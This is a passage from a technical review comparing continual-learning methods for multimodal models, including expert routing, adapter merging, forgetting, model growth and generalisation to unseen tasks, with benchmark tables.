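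The study's benchmark arranges six vision-language datasets into ten tasks with increasing overlap. The comparison below includes elastic weight consolidation, which trains shared weights and penalises changes to those that were important for earlier tasks, and HiDe-LLaVA, an earlier method with task-specific experts.

| Overlap | Adapters after merging | SOCiaL | Elastic weight consolidation | HiDe-LLaVA | Joint training |
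|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks share content | 6 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 42.7 | 70.6 |
| All tasks share content | 3 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 34.0 | 70.5 |
| Tasks share identical examples | 3 | 69.3 | 59.5 | 38.8 | 62.8 |

HiDe-LLaVA did far worse than the method with shared weights because it sent similar inputs to different experts. On CoIN, where the tasks differ more, it scored 62.8%, compared with 49.0% for elastic weight consolidation. Isolating tasks in separate experts therefore helps when the tasks are distinct and can hurt when they overlap.

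The merged adapter still needed the brief further training, which raised its average on one pair of overlapping tasks from 69.9% to 86.8%. The result also depended on detecting the overlap. Accuracy on the first version of the benchmark stayed near 65% with coverage thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, but at 0.7 the method left redundant adapters unmerged and accuracy fell to 41.8%.

### Model size and stored data

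None of these methods needs to keep examples from old tasks, although several store a description of the old data. They differ more in what they add to the model.

| Method | Added for each task | Stored to protect or identify old tasks | Reported effect on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters with routing vectors | One adapter and its routing vectors | Nothing further | Drops of at most 0.8 points as the number of adapters grew from two to six |
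| CaRE | An expert, a router and a classifier in each layer | Nothing further | Not given separately from final accuracy |
| LLaVA-CMoE | Experts in selected layers and a router | An autoencoder and its usual scores | BWT of −3.6 |
| D-MoLE | A fixed budget of experts | An autoencoder and its error limit | BWT of −1.5 |
| SOCiaL | One adapter, fewer after merging | A Gaussian mixture | Not given separately from final accuracy |
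| CP-MoE | Nothing permanent | The importance of each weight and a copy of its old value | Average forgetting of 0.35 points |

The effects come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Model growth is easier to compare. CP-MoE stays the same size, but its fixed set of experts must eventually handle many tasks. Most of the other methods grow by a roughly constant amount per task.

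CaRE's routers grow quadratically with the number of tasks, although the paper describes the model's growth as linear. The router for task $t$ has one row for each of the first $t$ experts, so $T$ tasks need $T(T+1)/2$ rows in each layer. Going from 100 tasks to 301 raises the number of rows per layer from 5,050 to 45,451, about nine times as many.

SOCiaL reduces the number of adapters in the deployed model, but the developer still has to store the originals. If a later task joins an existing group, the method merges the whole group again from the original adapters, so that errors from repeated merging do not build up.

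### Tasks the model has never seen

Under task-level routing, an unseen task has no entry in the table that assigns tasks to experts. The developer can reuse another task's label, fall back on the pretrained model or train a new expert. Adding an untrained embedding for the new task's name does not help, because it contains no information about which experts would suit the task.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in Uni-Perceiver with attribute-level routing. They trained the model on image captioning but not video captioning. Since no attribute distinguishes video from still images, the router should send both tasks to the same experts. The router can also produce a route for a new combination of attributes, but that route isn't guaranteed to be good.

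They compared attribute-level routing with the dense model on videos from MSVD, a dataset of short clips with descriptions. The caption scores below measure overlap with human captions.

| Training on the new task | Base, dense | Base, with experts | Large, dense | Large, with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| Prompt tuning on 1% of the data | 59.5 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
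| Full fine-tuning | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 68.9 |

Without further training, the experts made little difference to captions. They helped more with finding the right video for a written description, a task also absent from training. On this task, the large model's success rate rose from 34.2% to 41.9%, and the base model's from 38.7% to 40.0%.

On GLUE, a set of text-understanding tasks, the version with experts beat the dense model on all seven tasks at both sizes. The average score rose from 77.6 to 80.5 in the base model and from 80.9 to 83.9 in the large one. But both versions were fine-tuned on each task before being tested on it, so these results measure how well the models adapt, not whether the attributes led to good experts for an unseen task.

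The experiments show that attribute-level routing keeps the dense model's ability to handle new tasks and sometimes improves it. Zhu and colleagues argued that it also handles new tasks better than a task-level router would, but they did not test this. In the video tests, the version with experts stored 35% to 43% more weights than the dense model, which may account for some of its advantage.
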